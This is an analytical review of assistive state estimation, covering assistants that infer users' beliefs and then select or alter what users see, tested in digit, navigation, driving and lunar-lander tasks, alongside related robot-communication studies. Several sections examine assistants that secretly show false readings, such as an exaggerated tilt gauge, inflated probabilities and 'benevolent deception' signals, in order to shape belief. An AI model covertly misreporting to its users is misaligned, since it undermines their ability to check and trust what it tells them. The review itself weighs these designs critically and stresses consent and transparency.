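For example, suppose a user hears that there is a computer in front of them. There is only one computer, and it is visible only from A. A user who knows where the computer is will be sure that they are at A, and one who does not will still consider all four locations equally likely. The user says afterwards that they were going to the kitchen. The best move towards it is to turn left at A and to walk forward at B, C or D. Assume a person who knows the state makes the best move with probability 0.9 and each of two other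 moves with probability 0.05.

| Recorded action | Probability if they know where the computer is | Probability if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Walk forward | 0.05 | 0.69 |

A step forward is almost 14 times as probable from a user who does not know where the computer is as from one who does, whereas a left turn would have been 3.4 times as probable from a user who knows. No single action is enough to establish whether the user knows, but the evidence accumulates over many steps.

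The averaging formula does not account for actions taken to gather information. It combines actions that would each make sense to someone who knew the state, and such a person has no reason to look around. A lost user might sensibly turn in a circle to hear about more objects, but the turns can only be explained in the model as mistakes or as signs of a false belief.

The method also assumes that users do not change how they plan or form beliefs once the assistant starts helping. Reddy and colleagues write that when users did adapt, this tended to improve their performance.

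### False beliefs and bad plans

ASE attributes systematic errors to false beliefs about the state. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) also considers false beliefs about how a system responds. A person flying a camera drone may misjudge its position from the picture, which the dissertation calls an error of perception, or may know its position but be wrong about how it responds to the joystick, which it calls an error of planning. In both cases, it assumes that the pilot acts almost optimally given what they believe. ASE handles only errors of perception. A separate experiment in the dissertation inferred players' beliefs about how a lunar landing game responds, and the model that best explained their actions had a slower game speed than the real game.

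People can plan badly even when their beliefs are true. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people who plan with limited resources and revise their plans as they go. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends that model to mistaken goals, plans and actions, which it says have received little attention compared with mistaken beliefs.

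ASE would wrongly attribute such mistakes to ignorance. Suppose the user in the example knows exactly where the computer is but walks forward because they haven't thought beyond the next corridor. The calculation would still favour ignorance of the computer by 14 to 1. After a few such steps, the assistant would stop mentioning the computer, although it is the best landmark available, and would instead tell the user where they are, which they already know. More data might reveal the error, since a poor planner goes wrong after hearing about any object, while an ignorant user does so only after hearing about certain ones. But the assistant could not identify the cause, because ASE has no model of a well-informed user who plans badly.

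There is also a more basic doubt about whether actions can reveal beliefs at all. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. A biased user recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. To this user, an option with a true success rate μ seems to succeed at the rate

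u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

If u is 0.8, v is 0.1 and the true rate is 0.5, the apparent rate is 0.45. An unbiased user whose option really succeeds 45% of the time will learn and choose exactly as the biased user does. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart. In their simulations, every classifier they tried stayed at 50% accuracy, even after 800 choices.

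The proof does not rule out ASE, because ASE also uses information about what the user observed, how the environment works and, afterwards, what the goal was. In the same simulations, an observer who also saw the outcomes could identify the biased user. However, the inference is only as reliable as this extra information. If the assistant's map of the building is wrong, it may attribute its own error to the user.

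Biechy and colleagues also prove that an observer can detect one kind of bias, a tendency to disregard evidence against one's beliefs, by deliberately making an option fail. The simulated test took 16 to 27 rounds, which they consider far too disruptive for real users. An ASE assistant could run a much milder test by occasionally naming an object that it infers the user doesn't know, but the algorithm doesn't include this step. Once it infers that the user ignores certain objects, it avoids mentioning them, so it gets no new evidence if the user later learns where they are.

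### Recognising a digit row by row

Reddy and colleagues tested ASE with 12 participants, 11 men and one woman, whose average age was 25. Two of the four tasks involved selecting what to show. The first used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Participants saw one new row of pixels at each step and guessed the digit from the rows revealed so far. The assistant could see the whole image from the start.

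For this task, the assistant used an assumed user model rather than a learned one. The model was a neural network trained to reconstruct an image from some of its rows, on the assumption that people form beliefs as the network does, one row at a time. At each step, the assistant tested every hidden row and revealed the one that should bring the network's internal summary closest to its summary of the full image. It tended to start with rows near the middle and rows with a lot of ink.

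Each participant labelled 25 digits, guessing 28 times for each. The researchers mixed three conditions (ASE, rows in random order, and rows from top to bottom) so that practice would not favour any of them. Their graph shows a large advantage for ASE over the top-to-bottom order, whose first few steps show the mostly blank upper edge of the image.

The advantage over random rows was much smaller. The paper reports a mean accuracy of 74.2% for assisted users and 71.7% for "unassisted" ones (F(1, 5452) = 7.97, p < .01). The second label is misleading. This test compared only the ASE and random-row conditions, so 71.7% is the accuracy with random rows. In the paper's other comparisons, "unassisted" means rows from top to bottom.

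The 2.5 points are an average over all 28 steps, and by the last step everyone has seen the complete image, so the average understates any benefit early on. However, the p-value is likely to be too low. The figure of 5,452 is close to the total number of guesses in the two conditions, about 5,600. The test therefore seems to have counted successive guesses about one digit as separate evidence, but someone who thinks they see a 7 at step 12 will probably still think so at step 13.

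Random rows are a strong baseline for digits because they quickly give a rough outline of the whole image, and they require no model of the user. For an assistant with a similar task, the experiment supports avoiding a bad fixed order more strongly than it supports building a predictive model.

### Finding the way on a grid

The navigation task tested whether ASE could learn a user model. Participants had 25 steps to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid. They could not see their position or which of four directions they were facing, which made 100 possible states. At each step, a line of text named one object directly in front of them, and a map marked where such objects could be found, if it included them.

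The environment had 78 objects in three equal groups:

- unique objects that were missing from the participants' map
- objects on the map that existed in several places
- unique objects on the map.

Only the last group of objects was very useful. The assistant knew where everything was and could see every object in front of the user, but it didn't know that the first group was missing from the map. Its user model had one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1, for how much weight users gave to objects in the first group, and the correct value was 0.

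Participants began with five episodes without assistance and five with a "naïve" version of ASE, which kept θ at 1. Half played the assisted episodes first. The naïve assistant often named unique objects from the missing group because it wrongly predicted that they would be very informative. The researchers then estimated θ to be 0 from the actions in both conditions, and from then on the assistant named only unique objects that were on the map.

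Participants reached the goal significantly faster with this assistant than without one, F(1, 11) = 18.02, p < .01. They also moved towards it faster than with the naïve version, according to the graph of their progress, though the paper gives no significance test for that comparison. Their questionnaire answers followed the same pattern, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

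| Statement | Unassisted | Naïve ASE | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could often infer my position and orientation | 5.50 | 5.67 | 6.83 |
| I often found the guidance helpful | 6.00 | 5.50 | 6.92 |
| I often forgot where I believed I was | 3.17 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

All the differences between ASE and no assistance were significant, and none of those between naïve ASE and no assistance were. The naïve assistant had the same objective and the same information about the building as the full one. It differed only in making a wrong assumption about the user, which was enough to remove the benefit that participants noticed.

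Participants always used the learned assistant last, after ten episodes of play, because it needed data from the other two conditions. Reddy and colleagues point out that performance was fairly constant over those ten episodes and improved sharply with the learned assistant, so practice probably explains little of the gain.

A more important limitation is that the assistant had little to learn. The researchers had already sorted the 78 objects into groups, so the assistant only had to estimate the weight of one group, not discover which objects people knew. One participant's data were too noisy to estimate even this weight, so the researchers pooled each participant's data with those of all earlier participants. This was reasonable because they had given everyone the same incomplete map. Real users know different things, so an assistant could not combine their data so simply.

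Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that better performance does not prove users had more accurate beliefs. The published version shows that the console prompted participants to type in every position and orientation they considered possible. These answers are a rough record of belief, and comparing them with the true positions would have tested the central claim fairly directly. But the reported results cover only progress towards the goal and the questionnaire.

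### What simulated users add

A simulated user's belief can be inspected directly, so the simulations in the paper's appendix can be used to answer questions that the human experiments could not. In one simulation, a user navigated one floor of a scanned house with 1,640 possible states and 34 kinds of object. The user took the path they believed was shortest and could process one object at a time. The assistant knew exactly how this user formed beliefs. Without ASE, the user heard the name of a randomly chosen visible object.

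| Condition | Reached the goal | Mean number of steps | Mean log-probability of the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random visible object | 73% | 70.9 | −1.70 |
| ASE | 100% | 38.6 | −0.72 |
| Randomly generated observation | 2% | 100.0 | −20.44 |

If the logarithms are natural, the user typically gave the true state a probability of about 18% without help and 49% with ASE. The assistant tended to mention objects like showers, paintings and gym equipment, while the unassisted user mostly heard about walls, floors and ceilings. The improvement in belief is nearly guaranteed, because when the assistant is certain of the state, ASE maximises the log-probability that the user gives to that state at each step. The shorter routes are better evidence that ASE helps, because its objective doesn't refer to the goal.

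Reddy and colleagues cite the very poor results of the last condition as evidence that random choice does well only on digits. But the log-probability in that condition is so low that the generated observations must often have been false, for example by naming objects that were not in view, whereas any random row of a digit is a true part of the image. The fairer comparison is with choosing a random visible object, which let the user reach the goal in 73% of episodes.

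Another simulation tested whether ASE could learn a user model far more complex than a single weight. The user was a neural network trained to recognise digits, and the assistant had to learn a second network to predict the user's response to each row. With enough data, this assistant outperformed one that assumed the user worked like its own network. The graph of its accuracy covers 2,000 to 10,000 training episodes, while a human participant in the digit experiment completed 25. To learn from so few episodes, an assistant needs a user model with only a few unknowns, and the designer must correctly guess what they are.

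### Users who forget

In ASE's Bayesian user models, a fact the user has understood keeps its effect on their belief, but real users forget. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model a user whose memories decay and infer the rate of decay while the user is still working.

The test is a T-shaped maze. A simulated user has to look into a room at the bottom to see an object, such as a ball, then walk to whichever arm at the top contains the same object. At every step, the user forgets each remembered sighting with probability θ, then works out a new belief from the sightings that remain, as though the others had never happened.

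The user acts optimally given this limitation, which leads to some recognisable habits:

- With θ = 0, the user looks once and goes straight to the correct arm.
- With θ = 0.4, they look several times before leaving.
- With θ = 0.7, they often forget on the way and go back to check.
- With θ = 1, they don't bother to look and pick an arm at random.

Looking repeatedly is sensible because the user can remember each sighting independently of the others. At θ = 0.4, the chance of remembering a single sighting for three steps is 0.6³, or 22%. If the user looks on five consecutive steps, the chance of remembering at least one sighting three steps after the last look is 42%.

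To infer θ, the assistant considers a range of possible values and simulates many copies of the user's memory for each. Whenever the user acts, it gives more weight to the copies that made the action likely and less to the others. If the user turns back to the room, values near 0.7 gain weight and the value 0 loses nearly all of its weight. This method, called *nested particle filtering*, estimates the user's fixed limitation and current belief together, so the assistant can tell both that a user is forgetful and that they have probably just forgotten the ball.

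The average error in θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and ended below 0.01. Similar values were hard to tell apart at first. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the assistant took some time to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 because both lead to much the same behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues then let the assistant choose between staying silent, reminding the user of an earlier sighting, and recommending an action. A reminder carried a small penalty and a recommendation a larger one. The assistant learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone, to give moderately forgetful users more reminders and recommendations, and to recommend actions to users who would forget a reminder immediately. It gave most of its help near the end of an episode, just before the user had to choose an arm.

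This approach fills several gaps in ASE. The assistant can repeat a fact because the user has probably forgotten it, and it can decide that a remark is not worth the interruption. It also updates its user model after every action instead of after every episode. In exchange, it needs to know the goal while it is helping and the correct form of the memory process in advance, with only the rate unknown.

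All the users were simulated with the same memory model that the assistant used to interpret them, so the small errors show that the inference works when the model is right. Human forgetting is less regular, and Zhu and colleagues say their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. They also assumed that users always believe reminders and follow recommendations only when unsure what to do, and no human data support either assumption.

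### Evidence other than task actions

A user's belief can fall behind the evidence because they forgot something or because they never noticed it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer from a driver's actions which objects tend to get the driver's attention. They applied the method to traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, but the drivers were again artificial agents.

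An assistant can also estimate a user's beliefs from what the user has had a chance to see. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a household robot that tracks a person's location and pose, works out which of the things it knows about were visible to them, and uses this to update its prediction of what they believe. If someone moves a cup while the person is in another room, the robot can predict that they still expect it in the old place. This method doesn't need a theory of how people plan, so a badly planned route does not distort the prediction. But the prediction will be wrong if the person looked towards the cup without noticing it.

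The most direct way to find out what people believe is to have them write it down. In *Learning Human Perception Dynamics for Informative Robot Communication*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 50 people online to correct an inaccurate map of a maze. As a robot moved through the maze and sent pictures, the participants added or removed walls on their map, earning a bonus for accuracy. Each edit showed how a picture had changed someone's belief, so the researchers did not have to deduce the change from a route and a goal.

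Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the edits from the current map, the robot's path and the latest picture. It learned some typical human errors, such as drawing a nearby wall in the wrong square. Its predictions were still far from exact, scoring 0.352 on a scale where 1 means the predicted and actual edits match exactly. A simpler formula based on distance scored 0.335.

The robot used this network to plan, several steps ahead, which pictures to send. In a study with 10 graduate students, it sent an average of 2.25 megabytes, compared with 76 megabytes for a robot that followed instructions and streamed video continuously. The students' maps were 49% accurate with the selected pictures and 43% accurate with the video, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few people. Unlike ASE, the robot's objective rewards any expected change to the operator's map, even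 one that puts a wall in the wrong place.

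## Replacing what the user sees

ASE can make up an observation as well as select one. Reddy and colleagues tried this in two video games, with the same 12 participants as in the digit and navigation tasks. In the first game, the assistant replaced late pictures with predicted ones. In the second, it turned a gauge away from its true reading.

### Predicted frames in a driving game

The players saw a car and the road from above and steered left or right. The picture updated normally for five steps, froze for five, and then updated again. Each step lasted a twentieth of a second, so by the end of a freeze the picture was a quarter of a second old. The assistant received the same late pictures as the player, but it could estimate where the car had gone since the last one.

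For this it used two neural networks that the researchers had trained on recordings of random driving. An *autoencoder* compresses each picture, 64 pixels by 64, into 32 numbers and can turn such numbers back into a picture. A recurrent network, which carries a summary from step to step, predicts how the scene will change given the player's steering. The compressing half of the autoencoder and the recurrent network together form the state encoder, and the other half of the autoencoder is the image generator. During a freeze, the assistant:

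1. generates a picture of the scene one step after the last true picture, taking the player's steering into account
2. feeds this picture back into the encoder as though it were a new observation
3. repeats the process until it reaches the present, at most five steps ahead, and shows the player the result.

An error in the first prediction carries over to the later ones.

As in the digit task, the user model was an assumption. In it, the player forms beliefs exactly as the assistant does, except that the player takes every picture to be current. Under this model, the best observation to show is a picture of the present. The players did notice the delay, so warning them that the picture was old would have given them no new information. But Reddy and colleagues report that the players still steered as if there were no delay.

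Each player drove three 50-second episodes with assistance and three without, in a counterbalanced order. The score rewarded covering new stretches of road and penalised leaving it. It was significantly higher with assistance, F(1, 11) = 41.01, p < .001. Unassisted players tended to hold the same steering action through a freeze, whereas assisted players could change it quickly. The questionnaire used the same seven-point scale as the navigation task, and all these differences were significant:

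| Statement (shortened) | Unassisted | ASE |
|---|---|---|
| I was able to keep the car on the road | 1.67 | 3.75 |
| I could often determine the car's position from the picture | 3.50 | 4.75 |
| I could tell that the picture was sometimes delayed | 6.83 | 4.25 |
| The delay made the task harder | 6.58 | 4.83 |

Even with assistance, the average for staying on the road was just below the midpoint of the scale, so the game remained difficult. In simulations with delays of up to 20 steps, predicted frames helped most when the delay was long, but assisted scores still fell as the predictions became less accurate.

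### Predictive displays for real vehicles

People who drive vehicles remotely have the same problem. In the simulations of *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a car stayed in its lane reliably when its video was less than 150 milliseconds late, but its completion rate collapsed as the delay rose from 150 to 225 milliseconds. An automatic controller steered the car, so the threshold for people may differ.

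Engineers have long used predictions to compensate for such delays. Khalil and Kwon (2026) write in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* that displays for remote vehicles have typically kept the late video and drawn a predicted path or the free space ahead on top of it. They tested whether general-purpose video generators could replace the video itself. They gave five models recent footage from a driving simulator and had each produce the next eight frames, about half a second of driving.

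All five models were 20 to 60 times too slow. The most accurate took 3.17 seconds per frame, but a new frame was due every 0.067 seconds. The fastest model's predictions were very inaccurate, and at low resolution they drifted towards a generic scene that no longer matched the road. The models received only images, so their predictions could not take into account that a driver had just turned the wheel. Khalil and Kwon did not compare the predictions with simply repeating the last frame, so it is unclear whether even the best ones would have been an improvement. They also used the models without training them for the task, and nobody drove using the predicted frames.

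*Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025) tested a preview image with 15 people, who performed five scans each. The preview helped them find the right view of a blood vessel faster and with less mental demand. With it, neither completion time nor effort differed significantly between a half-second delay and no delay. The researchers conclude that the display fully compensated for the delay's effect on effort, but with 15 people a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

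### An exaggerated tilt gauge

In the lunar lander game, players fired a left or right thruster to keep a descending spacecraft level. They tended to land at an unsafe angle, and Reddy and colleagues suspected that players underestimated slight tilts and corrected them too late. The assistant could rotate the tilt gauge but change nothing else in the picture. The researchers had blended the lander's body into the background, so players had to rely mainly on the gauge.

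The user model converts the gauge reading into a believed tilt. In degrees, it is

believed tilt = −180 + 360 × σ(θ₀ + θ₁ × reading)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the assistant learns θ₀ and θ₁ for each player. To make the believed tilt equal the true one, the assistant inverts the formula:

reading to show = [ ln( (180 + true tilt) / (180 − true tilt) ) − θ₀ ] / θ₁

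Suppose θ₀ is 0 and θ₁ is 1/180, which describes a player who sees roughly half of any tilt.

| True tilt | Belief with an honest gauge | Reading the assistant shows | Belief with that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 5° | 20° | 10° |
| 20° | 10° | 40° | 20° |
| 60° | 30° | 125° | 60° |

No gauge position could convey a tilt above 83° to this player, because the needle would have to turn past 180°. The curve also fits poorly with the researchers' explanation, which was that severe tilts were easy to see and slight ones hard. With θ₀ at 0, the model implies that the player perceives a smaller fraction of the displayed tilt as that tilt increases.

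The assistant learned the parameters by comparing each player's use of the thrusters with a fixed rule of firing whichever thruster counters the lean. Taken literally, this rule depends only on the direction of the lean. A player who sees 10° as 5° should fire the same thruster as one who sees it correctly, so the assistant cannot tell from the rule alone how much either player underestimates the lean. The fitted models tended to exaggerate the tilt, by amounts that varied between players, but some of this variation may reflect how readily each person pressed a key.

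With the altered gauge, players' average tilt was significantly smaller, F(1, 11) = 6.30, p < .05. They also found it easier to tell when the lander was tilted (6.33 against 5.67), though they felt hardly more able to straighten it in time (4.58 against 4.42, not significant). As in the navigation task, players completed the assisted episodes last, ten of them after ten unassisted ones, so practice could explain some of the gain. Reddy and colleagues again point to a sharp improvement when the assistant was introduced, but their graph shows the tilt only at step 80, which they chose because improvements tended to appear around that step. They also did not try a gauge that doubled every angle for everyone, so the benefit of fitting the distortion to each player is unknown.

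### Can a false reading produce a true belief?

In the driving game, the assistant shows its best estimate of the scene. In the lander game, it shows an angle it has calculated to be wrong. The justification is that people act on what they believe, so a display should be judged by the belief it leads to.

*From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (2024) formally treats an illusion as a wrong conclusion about the state. In one of its examples, a robot works out its position from its distance to a tower. If someone secretly moves the tower, the robot still measures the distance correctly but gets its position wrong. By the same logic, if the robot's map had the tower in the wrong place, moving the tower to match the map would correct the robot's conclusion.

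The argument works for the tilt, but the player also has a belief about the gauge. A player who trusts the gauge and correctly thinks the tilt is 10° is wrong about where the needle points. ASE doesn't account for this error because the state in its model consists only of the lander's angle. The error matters as soon as the player uses the reading for something else. If a manual says to abandon the landing above 15°, a player who checks the needle against the marks on the dial will see 20° and abandon a safe landing.

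The experiment also leaves open whether the exaggeration produced true beliefs. A player might read the gauge perfectly but wait until it passes 10° before firing. If the gauge doubles every angle, they will fire at a true tilt of 5° while believing it is 10°, so they will fly more level and land better despite the false belief. Reddy and colleagues describe underestimation only as a possible reason for the improvement. Asking players to estimate the angle during the game would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

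### When the user adapts

A player who at first reads 20° as 10° may learn with practice to read the gauge accurately. If the assistant still shows 20° when the true tilt is 10°, the player will now overestimate the tilt by 10° and would do better with an undistorted gauge. ASE refits its user model after each episode, so it could eventually correct this, but only after some flights with the wrong distortion.

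Reddy, Levine and Dragan observed that adaptation tended to help, and Reddy repeats this unchanged in the 2022 dissertation. The observation comes from sessions in which each player flew the assisted lander for only about 100 seconds in total.

Research on movement gives more reason for concern. In experiments such as *Altering visual feedback during reaching*, people adapt to a virtual arm that moves more or less than their own. Such experiments test for after-effects, which are errors that persist once the distortion is gone. *Sense of ownership is linked to the speed of visuomotor adaptation* reviews research in which after-effects tend to be larger when the distortion builds up gradually and when people are less aware of it. A secret distortion that an assistant adjusts a little after every flight would meet both conditions. But reaching for a target differs from reading a gauge, so the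 size of any after-effect in a cockpit is hard to guess.

Replacing what the user sees can also be a way to produce lasting change. *Self++* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a virtual-reality display exaggerated people's physical abilities. This led them to expect more of their bodies, so their real movements stayed better afterwards.

### When the user finds out, or the prediction is wrong

Suppose the player learns that the gauge doubles every angle and starts halving what they see. At a true tilt of 10°, the needle points to 20°, the player perceives it as 10°, and they conclude that the tilt is 5°. This is the same mistake they made with the accurate gauge. A player who suspects a distortion but does not know its size is worse off, because they can no longer interpret the gauge at all.

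Jones, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Improvements in Cycling Time Trial Performance Are Not Sustained*, gave 17 trained cyclists challenging or deceptive feedback during time trials. The cyclists improved, but the improvement did not carry over to a later trial, after the researchers had disclosed the deception. Shei, Adamic and colleagues (2017), whose own experiment had turned out differently, replied in a commentary that differences in method could explain the conflicting results. For example, the avatar on the screen in their final trial may have acted as a competitor. Feedback of this kind aims to motivate people rather than correct a misperception, so it is only loosely comparable to the gauge.

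A user who compares the altered gauge with a second instrument may discover the distortion or draw the wrong conclusion. If an unaltered instrument reads 10° and the altered gauge reads 20°, a sensible operator will suspect that one of them is broken. An assistant that alters one gauge therefore undermines the kind of comparison that Vista used to detect sensor faults. The lander experiment could not show this problem because the players had almost nothing to compare the gauge with.

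Predicted frames can hide a delay from the driver. If a pedestrian steps into the road during a freeze, neither the frozen picture nor the predicted one will show them. A driver can tell that a frozen picture is old and respond by slowing down, but a predicted picture looks live. In the driving game, assisted players were less aware of the delay, which made the game more comfortable but also made it harder to tell when to be careful.

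The user model can be wrong as well. If the video from a car travelling at 20 metres per second arrives a quarter of a second late, the car is 5 metres ahead of where the video shows it. An experienced remote driver may have learned to correct for this. If the assistant makes the same correction, the driver will steer as if the car were 5 metres ahead of its real position.

### Adjusting a probability for its reader

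The inverse that corrects the tilt gauge has a close parallel in weather forecasts and loan decisions. In *prospect theory*, a model of how people judge risks, a stated probability p feels like

w(p) = p^γ / ( p^γ + (1 − p)^γ )^(1/γ)

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, set γ to 0.71, a value from a survey of Americans. At that value, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, so their display shows roughly 90% when the model's probability is 80%. They tested this on 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity and 175 who decided whether to approve loans, with a separate group for each of five displays. In both tasks, decisions followed the predictions more closely with the adjusted figures than with the accurate ones, and reported trust did not change. This does not show that people made better decisions. A percentage, unlike a needle's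 angle, also has a public meaning, so someone who repeats "90%" to a colleague, or counts how often such forecasts come true, will find that it is wrong.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found a benefit from figures that were wrong in the opposite direction. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous, then practised with a classifier that was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were more confident, and a third saw only its verdicts. In a later test without the classifier, only the first group's calibration had improved, with its error falling from 0.063 to 0.041. This group had learned to be less certain in general, but showed no sign of having learned which cells were difficult.

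The two experiments have different implications because one measured how closely people followed a display and the other measured how well they judged without it. An assistant cannot tell which distortion helps until someone decides which of these is the goal. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* rejects secret misreporting in either case and argues that the model's calibrated probability should remain available and that any adjustment for the learner should be explicit.

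### Accuracy, consent and the ability to check

The best argument for altering displays is that unaltered ones can mislead people in predictable ways. The frozen picture misled the drivers even though they knew it was old, which suggests that some misperceptions persist even after people are told what causes them. If so, an assistant could tell users that it had corrected a display without losing the benefit of the correction, but the driving experiment did not test this.

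Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, modelled self-driving cars that signal their intentions to others on the road. A misleading signal could improve safety in 40 of 484 cases, or 8.3%, if the deception succeeded. The signals made encounters less efficient when participants had little trust in them. Designers therefore have to weigh any safety gain in those 40 cases against the loss of trust that deception could cause in the others.

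Consent is easiest when the user requests the change. *ShadAR* (2026) describes an augmented-reality system that alters the wearer's view on request, and one workshop participant asked for broccoli to look like fried chicken. The wearer knows what is really on the plate. But 17 of the 63 workshop requests were to change how other people looked, and those people had no say. The researchers want both wearers and bystanders to control what a system may change, and they warn that commercial or ideological interests could shape what people see. A user who cannot inspect the distortion cannot tell a correction from a manipulation, because both look like an ordinary display.

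Predicted frames are easier to justify because they show the assistant's estimate of what is really there, and a coloured border could mark them as predictions. The older overlays go further by leaving the real video visible underneath. Such marks take some of the user's attention, but they let a driver see when the picture is a prediction and slow down.

The false gauge is harder to defend because an honest design could have much the same effect. A needle could swing 20° for every 10° of tilt, on a dial with the number 10 printed at the 20° position. The needle would exaggerate the movement, but the number would be correct and would agree with other instruments. The assistant in the lander game couldn't do this because it could change only the needle's angle.

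Some signals can hardly be false. Reddy proposes using ASE to choose patterns of touch feedback for people who control devices through brain implants. A vibration on the skin has no prior meaning to contradict, so the assistant can choose whichever pattern the user interprets best.

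## Household and rescue robots

Assistive state estimation can be used without knowing the user's goal, but it may produce remarks the user has no use for. A household robot can often infer the goal, for example when the user has asked for help setting the table or is already carrying forks to it. The robot can then leave out any fact that would not change what the user does next.

Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024) designed an assistant on this principle, called GOMA (Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment), and tested it in simulated kitchens and homes. The user and the robot each see only part of the building, so each may know where to find something the other is looking for. Aligning their beliefs about every object would take far too many messages, so GOMA aligns only the beliefs that affect their plans.

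### Scoring a remark by how it changes the plan

GOMA breaks the state into parts, such as the location of each object. The robot may mention a part only if its own belief about it has an entropy below a set limit, which keeps it from passing on guesses. It gives each fact f that passes this test a score:

score of telling f = D( user's plan after hearing f ‖ user's plan now ) − C

A plan here assigns a probability to each action the user might take next, and C is a fixed penalty for speaking. Saying nothing scores zero, so the robot speaks only if some fact would change the plan by more than C.

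Suppose C is 0.5 bits and the user needs a plate but doesn't know where to find one. They are equally likely to look first in the fridge, in the cabinet, in the dishwasher or on the coffee table. The robot knows that there is a plate on the coffee table and salmon in the fridge. Mentioning the plate would make the user certain to go to the coffee table, a change of 2 bits, so it scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Mentioning the salmon wouldn't change the user's plan, so it scores −0.5.

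The robot can also ask the user questions. It scores each question by how much the answer would change its plan, using its estimates of what the user might know.

A remark that greatly changes a user's plan may improve it only slightly. Suppose a user is 99% likely to fetch a glass from a cabinet ten steps away, and the robot knows of another glass nine steps away. Telling them reverses the odds, a change of 6.5 bits, but saves only one step. A second user is choosing at random between two rooms, and the wrong one would waste 20 steps. A remark that makes them 99% likely to choose the right room saves almost ten steps on average, but changes the plan by only 0.9 bits. If C were 1 bit, the robot would speak to the first user and not to the second. The value calculation for the Space Shuttle displays would rank the remark to the second user higher, but it needs a utility for every outcome.

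### Choosing words and actions in the same step

At each step, the robot:

1. updates its belief from what it sees and what the user says
2. revises the probabilities of the user's possible goals, using a language model to interpret their actions and messages
3. draws a sample of goals and beliefs the user might have, and runs a planning program on each, with and without each fact it could mention
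4. picks the message with the highest score, and the physical action with the highest average probability in its own plans for the sampled goals
5. speaks and acts, then starts again.

The language model GPT-4 turns the chosen fact into a sentence. The robot then assumes that the user has heard and believed it, so it has no reason to repeat the fact if the user was not listening.

Both choices depend on the same goals and beliefs, but the score covers only what the robot could say now. So the robot would not look in a cupboard just to have something useful to tell the user.

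### Cooking and housework

The first test used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which the two cooks work in separate rooms and cannot see each other. Both know the recipe. Cooked food loses value as it cools, so the cook who makes the burger needs to know when the chips will be ready. A computer program played the user. Ying and colleagues ran each of four recipes ten times and added up the steps, the messages and a penalty for cold food:

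| Assistant | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| GOMA | 58.06 |
| Silent | 65.05 |
| Reports every finished subtask and regularly asks about progress | 72.0 |

With GOMA, a meal took 46.76 steps on average and the penalty was 7.85, which works out to only three or four messages per meal. The assistant that followed a fixed reporting routine did worse than the one that stayed silent.

The second test used VirtualHome, a household simulator, with tasks such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher. The robot had to infer the goal, because the simulated user asked for help with only part of the task. In one example, the robot worked out that the user needed two plates and two forks. When it saw the user open the fridge, it told them the plates were on the coffee table.

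GOMA finished in 20.08 steps on average. Ying and colleagues report this as a speedup of 55.8% over a user working alone, which by their formula means about 36% fewer steps. They also tested CoELA, an assistant based on a language model, which had achieved the best previous results in VirtualHome. It sent about three messages per task, all about its own search. When asked for a fork, for example, it reported which cabinet it had found one in but did not mention objects the user was still looking for. Another assistant picked facts at random from those the user did not know. It sent 5.41 messages per task, and enough of them were useful that it did slightly better than a silent assistant.

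This small advantage disappeared when 10 people replaced the simulated user. The simulated user had taken in every message, but the participants stopped paying attention to the assistant after too many irrelevant remarks. GOMA again gave the greatest speedup, and participants rated it best on all four questions about helpfulness and communication. They also thought that only GOMA understood their goal, although CoELA inferred goals by the same method. But the experiment had just 60 trials across five conditions, about 12 each, so its ranking is less certain than the simulations' ranking.

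### Showing a rescuer what is in the wagon

Robots can also reveal facts through what they do. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) is about help that the user has not asked for and might not notice. In one example, a rescue commander has to find a medkit. The commander has a map of the floor but does not know which room the medkit is in, and cannot see what the robot does inside the rooms. The robot knows where everything is and has its own task of taking a fire extinguisher to room E. It puts both items in a wagon, shows the commander the contents and leaves the wagon in room E, so the commander can go straight there. If the robot had not shown the contents, the medkit would still be in room E, but the commander would have to search for it.

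The planner treats the commander's belief as a list of states they still consider possible, without probabilities. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out many sequences of robot actions and concentrates on those that have done well so far. For each sequence, it:

1. updates the list according to what the commander would see, which may be nothing
2. finds the cheapest plan for the commander that would work in every state on the list
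3. rejects the sequence if this plan is no cheaper than the commander's plan without help
4. scores the rest by the commander's cost and the number of steps the robot takes.

The robot's steps count because the commander has to wait and make sense of them. The parameter α sets how much they count. In one problem, the commander's cost without help was 15. With α at 0.2, the robot reduced it to 3 in a joint plan of 14 steps. Raising α to 0.8 shortened the joint plan to 8 steps but left the commander's cost at 5. The planner took about four minutes for each rescue problem. The figure of 15 is for a commander who cannot adapt their plan to anything they see on the way, so it probably overstates the cost of a real search.

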